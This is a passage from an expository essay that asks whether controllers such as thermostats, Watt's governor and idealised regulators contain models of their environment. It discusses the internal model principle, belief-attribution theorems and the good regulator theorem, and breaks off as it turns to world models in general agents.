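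The frozen integrator is therefore better described as "stuck output", provided we add that past errors determined the value where it stuck. In normal operation, the integral term works as a running estimate of the required power. Calling it a prediction adds little, since the thermostat never compares it with anything.

Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* describes a device similar to the frozen integrator. A smoke detector on a ceiling has to warn people about heavy fumes that linger near the floor after a fire, but it can't sense them there. The designer therefore puts a capacitor between the detector's switch and the alarm, which stores charge while the fire burns and keeps the alarm ringing afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge corresponds to the amount of fumes even though the device has no contact with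 them.

Facchin argues that once the designer adds a timer and a heat-sensitive switch to catch false alarms, the capacitor has all four of Gładziejewski's features, although it works only as a battery. Facchin concludes that these features are not enough for representation. The comparison with a thermostat is close, because analogue electronic controllers usually store the integral as charge on a capacitor. On Facchin's view, one can fully understand such a device without mentioning representation.

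### Why the linear theorem holds up better

An explanation may have to mention a match even if Facchin is right about the word "representation". If the alarm stops when the last fumes clear, that is because the capacitor runs down at about the rate the ventilation removes them. The linear theorem is about matches like this one, and Thobani's counterexamples weaken it much less than they weaken the general definition.

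None of the three objects could serve as the internal model in a linear regulator. The rock has no connection to the heater, so the room would settle at the outdoor temperature no matter how neatly the rock's states grouped. A clock that varied the heating on a fixed daily schedule would have the right period, but the temperature error could not adjust the size or timing of that variation. The spring stores nothing, so it would supply no power when its input was zero, just like the proportional thermostat.

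Nobody can create the match by choosing a convenient way to group the controller's states, either. The controller's output is a fixed weighted sum of those states, and its poles depend only on the controller. An engineer could take it off the wall, feed it a brief pulse on a workbench, and find out from the response which signals it can sustain, without knowing anything about the weather.

The copied dynamics also have a function, which is to produce the signal that cancels the disturbance. This is easiest to see with a changing signal. Under the earlier daily swing of 5 degrees either side of 0 °C, the proportional-integral thermostat left a swing of 0.84 degrees in the room. The table shows the effect of adding oscillators of different periods to that thermostat, each with a gain K_o of 0.02 watts per degree-second.

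| Period of the oscillator | Swing in room temperature |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.91 degrees |
| 30 hours | 0.42 degrees |
| 25 hours | 0.13 degrees |
| 24 hours | none |

The controller's success depends on how well the oscillator's period matches that of the weather, and a badly matched oscillator is worse than none. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski look for the same graded effect in the rat.

The 24-hour oscillator also gives a clearer result when the sensor freezes. The heater's output keeps rising and falling by 500 watts in step with day and night, and the room stays at 20 °C as long as the weather repeats. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski consider a system much like this one, which has no senses but has an internal process that keeps pace with its surroundings. They say that only the similarity between the two processes can explain the system's success, and they count it as having a structural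 representation.

If the weather then stays constant at 0 °C, the thermostat continues to heat more at night and less by day, and the room temperature swings 1.33 degrees either side of 20 °C. "Stuck output" no longer describes the fault, because the output is changing. The heating is timed for cold nights that don't come, and the period, size and timing of this mistake can all be read from the oscillator.

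Even so, the oscillator can't do what Seligman and his co-authors wanted from a model. It can only generate a future in which the load keeps repeating, so it can't try out another or compare two heating plans. Thobani is right that the principle doesn't support claims about brains that simulate the results of their actions. In the general case, this is because even a rock can meet the definition of a model, but in the linear case it is because the theorem proves the need for only a modest kind of model.

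## Models that an observer attributes to a controller

The tests so far have looked for a model inside the controller. Some writers think a device as simple as a thermostat contains no model. Others think a model is an observer's interpretation of a device, so looking inside the device is the wrong way to find one. Much of this argument has been about the eighteenth-century governor that kept steam engines at a steady speed.

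### What the governor's arms stand for

In James Watt's governor, the engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed the steam engine's centrifugal governor as a prototype for cognition, in place of the digital computer. A computer regulating the engine's speed would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again, storing numbers that represent the speed and the pressure. The governor stores no such numbers, and van Gelder denied that even the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed.

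Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), answers van Gelder point by point. Van Gelder had noted that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and Bechtel replies that they rely on the idea without using the word. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to turn speed into something the valve linkage could use. Van Gelder had also said that a correlation between arm angle and flywheel speed would not make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, but thinks the correlation only needs a user as well, and that the valve is the user in the governor.

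Van Gelder even doubted that arm angle correlates with engine speed, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing. Bechtel considers this lag ordinary misrepresentation, which any account of representation has to allow. Van Gelder considered his deepest objection to be that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the notion of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why one thing can't stand in for another while the two are coupled. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that most of the discomfort with calling the governor representational arises because its parts all act on each other by force.

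Bechtel's replies are convincing but establish little about models. The arm angle is a reading of the present speed, much like a thermometer's reading of temperature, and Bechtel himself calls it a very low-level representation. It isn't even clear that the angle represents speed. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) sets out the standard equations, in which the angle of a settled governor depends only on the load on the engine, and the speed then follows from the angle. An observer could equally well say that the angle represents the load.

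The same equations show that the governor regulates imperfectly. The engine's settled speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the load, so 10% more load leaves it running almost 5% slower. The governor therefore resembles the proportional thermostat, and the internal model principle doesn't apply to it.

### Control without a model

Perceptual control theory, which William Powers set out in 1973, describes behaviour as the control of perception. It treats an organism as a hierarchy of feedback controllers, in which higher controllers set the target values for lower ones, down to those that set the tension in each muscle. On this view, a controller needs only its error signal, not information about the disturbances it resists.

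Richard Kennaway takes this position on thermostats and cruise controls. He defines a model as a piece of mathematics in which certain quantities correspond to properties of the thing modelled, and relationships between those quantities correspond to physical relationships. He accepts that a Smith predictor contains a model in this sense, but a thermostat doesn't, because its rule "turn on below one temperature, turn off above another" acts on the room without describing anything. Even if one calls the curve of a bimetallic strip a model of the temperature, a plain thermometer also contains a model in that sense, without controlling anything.

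Critics reply that the thermostat works only because its designer understood heating. Kennaway agrees that the designer had a model, but says that it stayed with the designer. Once installed, the thermostat depends on what the designer put into it, not on the reasoning behind it. Other critics propose that a controller has a model whenever it carries information about its surroundings, which is close to Ruffini's definition. Kennaway objects that people use the word "model" this loosely only when they discuss thermostats.

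Kennaway's verdict is right for the on-off and proportional thermostats. It doesn't extend to every controller that runs on an error signal alone, because the error is only the input, and the internal model principle is about what such a controller must already contain. The thermostat with a 24-hour oscillator receives only the error. Its two stored numbers and the rule connecting them correspond to the daily heat load and how it changes, so they seem to be a model by Kennaway's own definition.

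An observer also can't infer an implicit model from a controller's gains alone, because the same linear controller can be optimal for several different combinations of plant, disturbance and goal. To infer the plant, the observer first has to specify the disturbances and the goal, neither of which can be determined from the controller.

### Reading beliefs into a machine

Some theorists conclude that the observer's choices belong in the definition of a model. Their central tool is the interpretation map, which assigns a belief about the outside world to each state of a machine. Baltieri and colleagues trace it to *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), where the beliefs are probability distributions. Virgo and colleagues use a simpler version, in which a belief is a set of environment states that the machine is taken to consider possible.

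An observer can't assign these sets at will, because they have to change in a sensible way as signals arrive. Time advances in ticks. At each tick, the controller takes an action that depends on its state x. The environment then moves to a new state and sends back a signal s, and the controller moves to a new state x′. Let B(x) be the belief that the observer assigns to x. The map is consistent if, for every state and every signal,

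update(B(x), a, s) ⊆ B(x′)

Here a is the action taken in state x. The left side contains every environment state that can result from a state in B(x) after one tick under a and that would have produced the signal s. The new belief must include all of these states. It may include more, which amounts to losing information.

Virgo and colleagues give a detective as an example of a machine that is natural to interpret this way. In a small version that illustrates the rule, there are four suspects, and each witness clears one innocent person. The detective's state is the list of names not yet crossed out, and the observer assigns to each list the belief that the culprit is somebody on it. When a witness clears Brown, the possible culprits are everyone else on the old list. The detective crosses Brown out, so the belief assigned to the new list is exactly the updated belief. After three witnesses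 have each cleared a different person, one name remains.

The environment that the observer describes may differ from the real one. For example, a detective with a wrong theory of how witnesses behave could still update consistently within that theory. If a signal arrives that is impossible under the theory, the left side of the condition is empty and the rule allows any new belief.

### From staying on target to having beliefs

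In 2025 Virgo and colleagues proved a good regulator theorem for this kind of model. It sets a very low standard for regulation. The observer first chooses a good set G, which contains the combinations of controller state and environment state that count as success. The controller is a good regulator if there is a set R of such combinations that

- is not empty,
- lies entirely within G, and
- is closed, meaning that a system that starts in R never leaves it.

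They call R a regulating set. The system doesn't have to reach R from elsewhere, so one suitable starting point is enough. Wonham's theorem requires the controller to run by itself when the system is on target, but that isn't required here, and the controller may have only a partial view of the environment. The good set can also concern the controller's own state, as when an animal regulates its body temperature.

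To get beliefs from R, the observer collects the environment states that R pairs with each controller state:

B(x) = all y such that (x, y) is in R

Applying the same procedure to G gives N(x), the environment states that are acceptable when the controller is in state x. The theorem states that the controller is a good regulator with sets G and R if and only if the beliefs B(x) are consistent, at least one of them is not empty, and B(x) lies within N(x) for every x. In the language of beliefs, the controller always believes that its goal is satisfied, and acts so that it can continue to believe this.

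We can prove this by checking each condition in turn. Suppose R is closed, the controller is in state x, and the environment is in some state y in B(x). Then (x, y) is in R, so the next pair (x′, y′) is also in R, and y′ is in B(x′). This is true for every y in B(x), so the update condition holds. Reversing these steps shows that a consistent belief map gives a closed set. R is non-empty exactly when some belief is non-empty, and R lies within G exactly when every B(x) lies within N(x).

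The theorem therefore translates between two descriptions of the same pairs of states. It needs hardly any assumptions because it adds no claim about how the controller works. Virgo and colleagues point out that the environment in the theorem can also be hypothetical. An observer can interpret a thermostat in a living room as having a model of a greenhouse if the thermostat could regulate that greenhouse.

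### The doorstop

A doorstop that holds a door open is a good regulator by this definition. It has one state, so it has one belief, which contains every environment state in R. If the world is in R now, it will still be in R at the next time step, so keeping the same belief is always consistent. R may be an intricate set, but the doorstop's single state doesn't distinguish between its parts. Like the rock and the spring, the doorstop meets a definition of "model" but barely fits the ordinary sense of the word. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously.

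They distinguish the detective from the doorstop because the detective is "intertwined" with the environment, so the detective's success depends on feedback passing through both. The task alone doesn't require this. Suppose the detective's only goal is never to cross out the culprit. A detective who crosses out nobody also meets that goal, and the observer can attribute to this detective the permanent belief that any of the four suspects may be guilty. The theorem covers both detectives, but the beliefs have content only for the first, because of how that detective works.

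### What the thermostats count as believing

Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat only to illustrate a good set, but their method is easy to apply to the three devices in the living room. The on-off thermostat has a switching band from 19.5 to 20.5 °C. If it reads the temperature once a minute while the outside stays at 0 °C, the room warms by less than 0.04 degrees or cools by less than 0.03 between readings, so the temperature overshoots each edge of the band only slightly.

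The table gives the beliefs that result from three regulating sets. All three keep the room between 19 and 21 °C.

| Regulating set | Temperatures possible when "on" | Temperatures possible when "off" |
|---|---|---|
| The switching band plus overshoot | 19.47 to 20.5 °C | 19.5 to 20.54 °C |
| The largest set within 19 to 21 °C | 19.00 to 20.97 °C | 19.02 to 21.00 °C |
| Only what follows a start at 20 °C with the heater on | a list of separate temperatures | another such list |

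Each row is a correct interpretation of the same thermostat in the same room. In the first two rows, the beliefs for "on" and "off" are almost identical, so the stored bit rules out only a narrow band of temperatures at one end of the range or the other. The bit determines whether the room is about to warm or cool, but an observer can learn almost nothing from it about how warm the room is. The beliefs in the last row are far more exact, but only because the observer chose to consider a single starting point.

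The environment's state can also include the outdoor temperature, with any steady value from −25 to 15 °C. The thermostat keeps the room between 19.4 and 20.6 °C at all of these values. The corresponding regulating set pairs both "on" and "off" with every outdoor temperature in that range. In this reading, the thermostat believes that the outdoor temperature is between −25 and 15 °C, and nothing that happens changes that belief.

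In the theorem's formalism, a controller acts on its stored state, so the proportional thermostat has to hold its latest reading until the next tick. An observer can then attribute to it an exact, constantly updated belief about the room's temperature, even though it has no lasting memory. Virgo and colleagues say that, with small changes to the theory, the controller could instead respond to a signal within the same tick. The thermostat would then need only one state and would have one unchanging belief. Whether its reading counts as a belief or a passing signal therefore depends on the choice of formalism, which recalls the dispute about the governor's arms.

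When the proportional-integral thermostat has settled, the room is at exactly 20 °C and nothing changes. In these settled states, if only the outdoor temperature can vary, an integral term of 2,000 watts corresponds to the belief that it is 0 °C outside. If the leakage can vary too, the same term corresponds to a vaguer belief, which covers every combination of outdoor temperature and leakage that needs 2,000 watts, even though the thermostat is unchanged.

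Allowing a wider range of room temperatures has the same effect. Suppose the leakage is fixed again, but any room temperature from 18 to 22 °C is acceptable. If the room starts at 20 °C with the integral term at 2,000 watts, the thermostat can keep it within that range for any steady outdoor temperature from −15 to 15 °C. The largest regulating set therefore makes all those outdoor temperatures possible at once.

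### The internal model principle as a special case

The beliefs attributed to the settled integrator don't overlap, unlike those attributed to the on-off thermostat. No outside conditions are compatible with both 2,000 and 3,000 watts. Baltieri and colleagues show that beliefs don't overlap in any model the general internal model principle provides. Their definition of a model includes a map from original states to model states. Reversing this map gives an interpretation in which each model state corresponds to the set of original states that map to it. These sets can't overlap, because each original state maps to only one model state.

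The two-position pointer that tracks whether a dial shows an even or odd number is a simple case. The observer assigns {0, 2} to "even" and {1, 3} to "odd". Suppose the pointer is at "even" and a signal reveals that the dial is at 0. Somebody using the dial's true rule would conclude that the dial will show 1 next, but the pointer has no state that means "exactly 1".

To keep the beliefs consistent, Baltieri and colleagues replace the true rule with a coarser one that lets either odd number follow either even number. The signal then makes no difference, because both 0 and 2 lead to {1, 3}. So in the Bayesian reading of the internal model principle, a controller on target is a reasoner that ignores its observations. This follows from the assumption that the controller runs by itself once it is on target.

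The detective, by contrast, depends on observations, and a list of three suspects overlaps with the next list of two. The on-off thermostat also responds to its readings throughout. The principle covers neither case, but interpretation maps cover both. Virgo and colleagues say that the earlier result can be seen as showing that "being a model" implies "having a model", and that theirs can be seen as covering devices that have a model without being one.

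### A Bayesian governor

The terms "being" and "having" a model come from a debate about the brain, in which theories of predictive processing hold that perception and action both serve to reduce prediction errors. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg tested how much this kind of description explains by applying it to Watt's governor.

They begin with a small statistical model of the engine from the governor's supposed point of view. Write A for the measured arm angle, A₀ for its settled value at the present load, and x for a hidden state that produces the measurement:

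A = x + noise

dx/dt = −c(x − A₀) + noise

The constant c sets how fast the hidden state is expected to return to A₀. The governor counts as having an estimate m of the hidden state and as minimizing free energy, which here is a weighted sum of two squared errors: the gap between the measured angle and m, and the gap between the estimated motion and the motion that the second equation predicts. It can reduce free energy by changing m, which counts as perception, or by changing the angle, which counts as action.

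If c is very large, the estimate settles at A₀ almost at once. The governor then "expects" the arms to be at A₀ whatever the measurement, and the only way left to reduce the error is to act:

rate of action = −(constant) × (A − A₀)

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg choose the constant to match the engine's properties, including the flywheel's moment of inertia. This gives the standard equation for small changes in the engine's speed. So one can describe the governor and engine exactly as an agent that reduces its prediction errors.

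Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg treat this success as a warning. They call it a "category mistake" to look for the statistical model inside the governor, because the noise terms express an observer's uncertainty and the large value of c is an observer's assumption. Physicists likewise don't explain Coulomb's law by supposing that an electron calculates its distance from another electron. The description also doesn't single out the governor as the agent, and they concede in a footnote that the engine could equally be regarded as the agent and the governor as its environment. If almost any system can be described in terms of prediction errors, the fact that a brain can be described that way is weak evidence about brains. They still value the mathematics as a common language for control theory, psychology and neuroscience.

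This reading also differs from the one Virgo and colleagues would give, because it merges a thermostat's belief with its goal, so that the device "predicts" 20 °C and heats the room to make the prediction come true. In the 2025 theorem, the belief B and the goal N are separate, and a thermostat in a room at 19.6 °C counts as believing something true. Both descriptions can fit the same device, and inspecting its wiring won't decide between them.

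### When an attribution is worth making

Virgo and colleagues place their work in a programme that aims to formalize Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. The observer chooses the boundary between agent and environment, the goal, and the regulating set, so different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same system. The system's dynamics limit which beliefs they can attribute, because the sets have to update consistently. Following Dennett, Virgo and colleagues regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real.

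The theorem guarantees that a stance is available for every good regulator, but not that the stance is useful. For the on-off thermostat it plainly isn't, because the two switching temperatures already predict everything the device will do, and the belief sets take longer to state. Because the theorem has so few assumptions, "Every good regulator has a model" becomes true without exception, but it no longer gives an engineer a reason to build a model first. Virgo and colleagues accept that consequence.

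A measure of how trivial a model is would recover some of the lost content, but researchers haven't agreed on one. Baltieri and colleagues define a trivial model as one that doesn't interact with the rest of the system, so that knowing its state gives no knowledge of anything else. That definition covers a clock in an empty house, but not a thermostat whose switch affects the room and whose beliefs hardly vary. Measuring the overlap between beliefs doesn't work well either, because the overlap depends on how often the thermostat takes readings. The on-off thermostat's two beliefs share about 93% of their combined range with readings once a minute and more than 99% with readings once a second, although the room feels the same. Virgo and colleagues suggest that numerical comparisons of interpretations might be possible, but leave the problem open.

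*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) proposes a practical test instead. According to the paper, the governor is at most a model from an outside observer's perspective, and the claim that a system *has* a model is warranted if it leads to new, testable predictions. Attributing a model to a thermostat adds no predictions to those we can already make from its wiring diagram. We have no such diagram for the detective, but if we say that the detective knows Brown has an alibi, we can predict that the detective will probably not spend the afternoon following Brown.

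## The good regulator theorem and its repair

Writers who cite the internal model principle often also cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. Thobani found such citations in psychology, neuroscience and robotics. One paper, which gives advice to new robotics students, uses both results to argue that learning an optimal policy requires learning a model. People tend to treat the principle as the rigorous version of the older theorem, whose title is easier to remember. Some take that title literally. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues that good regulation is no evidence of consciousness in machines, grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense".

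The internal model principle concerns a controller that receives an error signal over time and the motions that the controller can generate, but the good regulator theorem involves no time or dynamics. A disturbance occurs, the regulator responds once to the disturbance itself instead of the error, and an outcome follows. Conant and Ashby put error control aside because they believed that it always leaves some variation in the outcome. The proportional-integral thermostat does leave a temporary error when the weather changes, but a theorem about single responses can't describe how the thermostat then removes that error.

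### One disturbance, one response

The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which R and S determine together:

Z = ψ(R, S)

In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. S represents the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. Each state S has a known probability. A regulator is a rule p(R|S), which gives the probability of each response R in each state S. The rule can therefore depend on the exact state, as if the regulator could observe it perfectly.

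Conant and Ashby first call a regulator good if it keeps the outcome within a target set, such as the shots that hit the bird. For the proof they switch to a different standard, under which a good regulator makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂ [1/p(z)]

An outcome that is certain has zero entropy, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Low entropy makes an outcome predictable but not necessarily desirable, so a hunter who always misses in the same way scores as well on this measure as one who always hits.

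### Why the best regulators don't need to toss coins

Suppose that in some state s the regulator sometimes gives response r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Over all states together, z₁ has probability p and z₂ has probability q, and p is at least as large as q. Now let the regulator choose r₁ a little more often in state s and r₂ a little less often, so that an amount of probability δ moves from z₂ to z₁. The entropy changes at the rate

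dH/dδ = log₂ [(q − δ)/(p + δ)]

This is negative for any positive δ, because the numerator is smaller than the denominator. The change lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not one of the best. Therefore, in any given state, all the responses a best regulator might give lead to the same outcome.

Such a regulator can still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. If we pick one of those responses for each state and drop the others, the outcomes stay the same and we get a fixed rule:

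R = h(S)

Conant and Ashby call the regulator R a model of the system S because R's responses are the system's states "as seen through a mapping h". To keep the proof short, they assumed that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) shows that the proof doesn't need this assumption.

### A working heater and a dummy dial

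Two small cases show how much the rule h can vary. In the first, half of all days are mild (S = 0) and half are cold (S = 1). A heating controller with an outdoor sensor chooses low power (R = 0) or high power (R = 1). The room reaches the right temperature if the power suits the weather. The outcome is Z = S xor R, which is 0 when S and R are equal and 1 when they differ.

The second case is a dial on the wall of an office building whose central plant keeps every room at 20 °C. The dial isn't connected to anything, so Z is the same whatever the dial's setting.

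| Rule | R is a function of S | Entropy of Z, working heater | Entropy of Z, dummy dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = S | yes | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| R = the opposite of S | yes | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| R = 0 always | yes | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| R = S, but low power on a quarter of cold days | no | 0.54 bits | 0 bits |

With the working heater, only the first two rules are good, and both depend on the weather. The control has to distinguish cold days from mild ones, which is at least a modest reason to speak of a model. But the second rule counts as good because its result is consistently wrong. It overheats the room on mild days and underheats it on cold ones.

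With the dummy dial, every rule achieves zero entropy. The theorem excludes only the last rule, because it is random. A dial stuck at 0 is trivially a function of the weather, like Thobani's putter fixed at 63 degrees, so it counts as a model of the weather.

A later theorem, by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, does distinguish the two cases. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains it with an inequality, which in the present notation is

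ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(S; R)

ΔH is the entropy of S minus the entropy of Z. ΔH_blind is the largest ΔH that any response chosen without regard to S could achieve, whatever the probabilities of the states. I(S; R) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about S. With the working heater, a blind choice of power can't make the outcome more predictable than the weather, so ΔH_blind is zero. The rule R = S reduces the entropy by one bit, so R must carry one bit of information about the weather. With the dummy dial, a blind choice already achieves the one-bit reduction, so R need not carry any information about the weather. The explainer treats mutual information as probably necessary for a world model, but not sufficient.

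### What the title overstates

"Every good regulator" is already too strong. Thobani points out that the proof shows only that *some* best regulator is a function of S; others that do equally well may not be. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this in their comments on the theorem and call the exceptions unnecessarily complex. But a regulator is "simple" in this sense only if its responses involve no randomness, and Thobani notes that such a regulator could be harder to build than one with some randomness.

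The larger problem is the word "model". Conant and Ashby's summary describes a regulator "isomorphic with the system", which suggests that the two match state for state. The theorem gives only a mapping, which may send every state to the same response, as it does for the stuck dial. After listing many possible meanings of isomorphism, Conant and Ashby remarked that one could assert almost anything and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions", but they believed that their own definition was substantial enough to avoid this problem.

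Later readers have mostly disagreed. The mathematical physicist John Baez got stuck on the paper because it uses basic notation in unusual ways and doesn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. He had to guess at the core of the theorem. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. His simplest example is a regulator that receives the system's state and passes it on unchanged. It counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is, without doing any modelling.

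Harwood adds that the theorem constrains only which response goes with which state, so any mechanism that produces those responses will do. For the working heater, a single wire from the outdoor sensor to the power switch is enough. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) credits Conant and Ashby with inspiring many people, but describes the theorem's premises as very unlikely to hold in real settings.

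### Does it cover thermostats?

In the comments on Harwood's post, Kennaway objects that the theorem doesn't apply to control systems. The theorem's regulator has no access to the outcome, whereas an ordinary thermostat measures only the outcome. The set-up also leaves out time, and the outcome can't affect the system. Kennaway asks for one practical example that fits the theorem.

Harwood replies that the set-up is a toy model and that no practical example is likely to meet all these objections. He is interested in what goal-directed behaviour implies about an agent, and doesn't expect the theorem to help anyone build thermostats. He adds that reducing entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal. A thermostat could average 25 °C while letting the room vary between −25 and 75 °C, but a better one would keep it in a narrow range. Kennaway answers that an equally narrow range around 40 °C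 would be worse, because what matters is reaching the goal.

Kennaway is right about ordinary feedback. Conant and Ashby claimed that their theorem applies to error control too, because the proof doesn't refer to the regulator's inputs, but the theorem explains little about the thermostats. The on-off thermostat keeps switching its heater on and off in unchanging weather, so its response is not a function of the weather. Once settled, the proportional-integral thermostat does satisfy R = h(S), if S includes the outdoor temperature and the leakage. But h is then just the heat balance u = k(20 − T_out), which holds for anything that keeps the room at 20 °C. The theorem adds nothing to that equation and doesn't explain how the thermostat reached the right power.

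The class II heating control comes close to the set-up, though neither of them mentions it. The control has no room sensor, and its compensation curve is a mapping h from the outdoor temperature to the water temperature.

*Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) addresses the complaint about wrong targets. It replaces entropy with a measure of how far the outcomes are from a chosen goal. In one example, it rains half the time, and an agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather. An agent that ignores the weather and always stays at home fails every time, so its outcomes have zero entropy. Because a blind policy like this can achieve such low entropy, the Touchette–Lloyd inequality can't show that an agent with a 99% success rate has any information about the weather. If the goal is success, the best blind policy achieves it only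 half the time, and the new theorem shows that the 99% agent has information about the weather.

### When the regulator can't see everything

The belief-based theorem of 2025 covers every good regulator, but only by counting trivial models as models. Wentworth instead adds conditions so that the model must have some content. He first gives the regulator an observation X instead of the state S, and changes its goal from low entropy to high expected utility so that some outcomes are better than others.

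The most that anyone can know about the state after seeing X is the posterior distribution P(S|X), which gives the probability of each state given X. For example, if the newspaper and the radio are equally reliable and both forecast a 10% chance of frost tonight, a gardener faces the same decision after either forecast and has no need to respond differently to them. So the simplest optimal regulator responds differently to two observations only if they lead to different posteriors.

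Wentworth wasn't sure that this also holds when the aim is low entropy, because the best response to one observation can then depend on the responses to others. With the working heater, for example, low power always gives outcome 0 on mild days and 1 on cold days. The outcome is certain once we know the weather, but over all days together Z is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Harwood proved in 2025 that the result still holds when the aim is low entropy, even if the outcome is partly random.

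This version still describes only behaviour. The regulator responds *as if* it had calculated the posterior and then discarded the observation. A table that lists a response for each forecast would behave the same way.

### Remembering before knowing the task

Wentworth's main theorem is about what the regulator stores. Information now arrives in two rounds. The regulator sees X and keeps some summary of it, M. It then learns Y, which determines the task, and chooses R using only M and Y. The outcome depends on R, S and Y. The theorem has four conditions:

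- The regulator's choices maximize expected utility.
- X arrives before Y, and the regulator has to carry anything it needs from X in M.
- M contains as little information as possible while still allowing optimal choices.
- The tasks are varied enough that, for any two observations with different posteriors, at least one task has a different best response.

Under these conditions, the memory distinguishes between two observations exactly when their posteriors differ:

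M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|x) = P(S|x′)

To prove this, Wentworth assumes for simplicity that each combination of observation and task has only one best response. If two observations have the same posterior, they pose the same decision in every task and so have the same best responses, which means storing them differently would waste memory. If their posteriors differ, some task requires different responses. The regulator can give different responses in that task only if M differs, because Y is the same in both cases.

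To apply the conditions to the gardener's evening, suppose the gardener hears one forecast in the morning and can't check it again. Covering the plants costs £1 of effort and prevents £4 of damage if there is a frost, so it is worth doing when the chance of frost is above 25%. Draining the garden pipe also costs £1 but prevents only £2 of damage, so it is worth doing only above 50%. The table shows the smallest memory that is enough, with a letter for each thing the gardener might need to remember.

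| Morning forecast | Chance of frost | Plants are the only task | Either task may come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 10% | A | A |
| Radio | 10% | A | A |
| Television | 40% | B | B |
| Farmers' bulletin | 80% | B | C |

If the plants are the only task, the gardener can decide in the morning and remember just "cover" or "don't cover". If the pipe may need attention too, the gardener has to distinguish 40% from 80%. If another bulletin gave 60%, the gardener would not need to distinguish it from 80% for these two tasks, but would for a task worth doing only above 70%. With enough tasks, the gardener has to remember every difference in probability, but nothing else about the forecasts.

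The new assumption combines this variety of tasks with limited memory, and the theorem needs both. With unlimited memory, the gardener could keep the newspaper and work out the probability in the evening, storing an observation instead of an estimate. With only one task, the gardener could store the decision. *Some remarks on regulator theorems no one asked for* similarly argues that for any single fixed goal, it is enough to predict how much utility each policy will bring, without modelling the rest of the environment. On this view, learning methods that succeed by estimating the value of actions without predicting the environment are not a counterexample to regulator theorems.

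Wentworth's conclusion is much stronger than R = h(S), but it is narrower than the word "model" might suggest. The stored letter B is only a label. To learn from it that the chance of frost is between 25% and 50%, an observer also has to know that the gardener in state B would cover the plants but leave the pipe alone. The memory preserves a set of probabilities for the present state S. A world model in the usual AI sense would also simulate how S changes and what each action would do to it, but the memory doesn't have to. The proof assumes exactly optimal choices and the smallest possible memory, and Wentworth gives no version for regulators that only come close. Theorems about goal-directed agents start from different conditions, including imperfect success.

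### A thermostat with one task

The proportional-integral thermostat has limited memory because its integrator compresses a long history of errors into one number. But if the setpoint is always 20 °C, that number has only one use, so the thermostat can store the same value, 3,000 watts, for the −10 °C day and for the open window.

If somebody turns the dial down to 18 °C, the two situations no longer need the same power. The room needs 100 × 28 = 2,800 watts in the cold weather, but 150 × 18 = 2,700 watts with the window open. A controller that had to switch straight to the correct steady power for whichever setpoint somebody chose, without any further readings, would have to remember which situation it was in. The correct powers at both setpoints are enough to calculate the leakage and the outdoor temperature. Lowering the setpoint by 2 degrees saves 200 watts in the cold weather and 300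 with the window open, which gives leakages of 100 and 150 watts per degree, and the outdoor temperature follows from the heat balance.

Real thermostats have a dial, and the integrator still stores only one number. One number is enough because the thermostat doesn't have to get the new power right immediately. After somebody turns the dial, the room misses 18 °C for some hours while the error corrects the integral term. In Wentworth's theorem, Y selects the task but carries no further information about S, so the regulator can't recover anything it failed to store. The thermostat can reach the new power without having stored it because it keeps measuring the temperature.

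## Do general agents have to contain world models?

Unlike a thermostat, an agent that pursues many goals often has to commit to an action before it gets any feedback, so it may need to know more in advance. The internal model principle concerns what successful controllers contain, so it might seem to show this already.

Harwood examined whether the general version of the principle could serve as a theorem that derives "agent-like structure" from successful behaviour. Such structure usually means a world model, a process that searches for good actions, and some representation of what the agent values. Harwood accepts Wonham's proof but concludes that the principle is not such a theorem. The match between controller and exosystem holds only while the system is on target, whereas an agent also has to understand the bad situations it is trying to leave. Wonham's theorem also leaves out randomness,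 and it doesn't require the controller to act on anything, so two clocks in different towns can meet its conditions.

The last complaint doesn't apply to the linear theorem, because its controller must supply the signal that cancels the disturbance. But a world model has to predict the effects of the controller's own actions, and the copy of the exosystem that the theorem requires contains no information about them.

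*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about models of that kind. The theorem assumes only that the agent is good at reaching goals, not that it works internally or was trained in any particular way.

### What the theorem assumes

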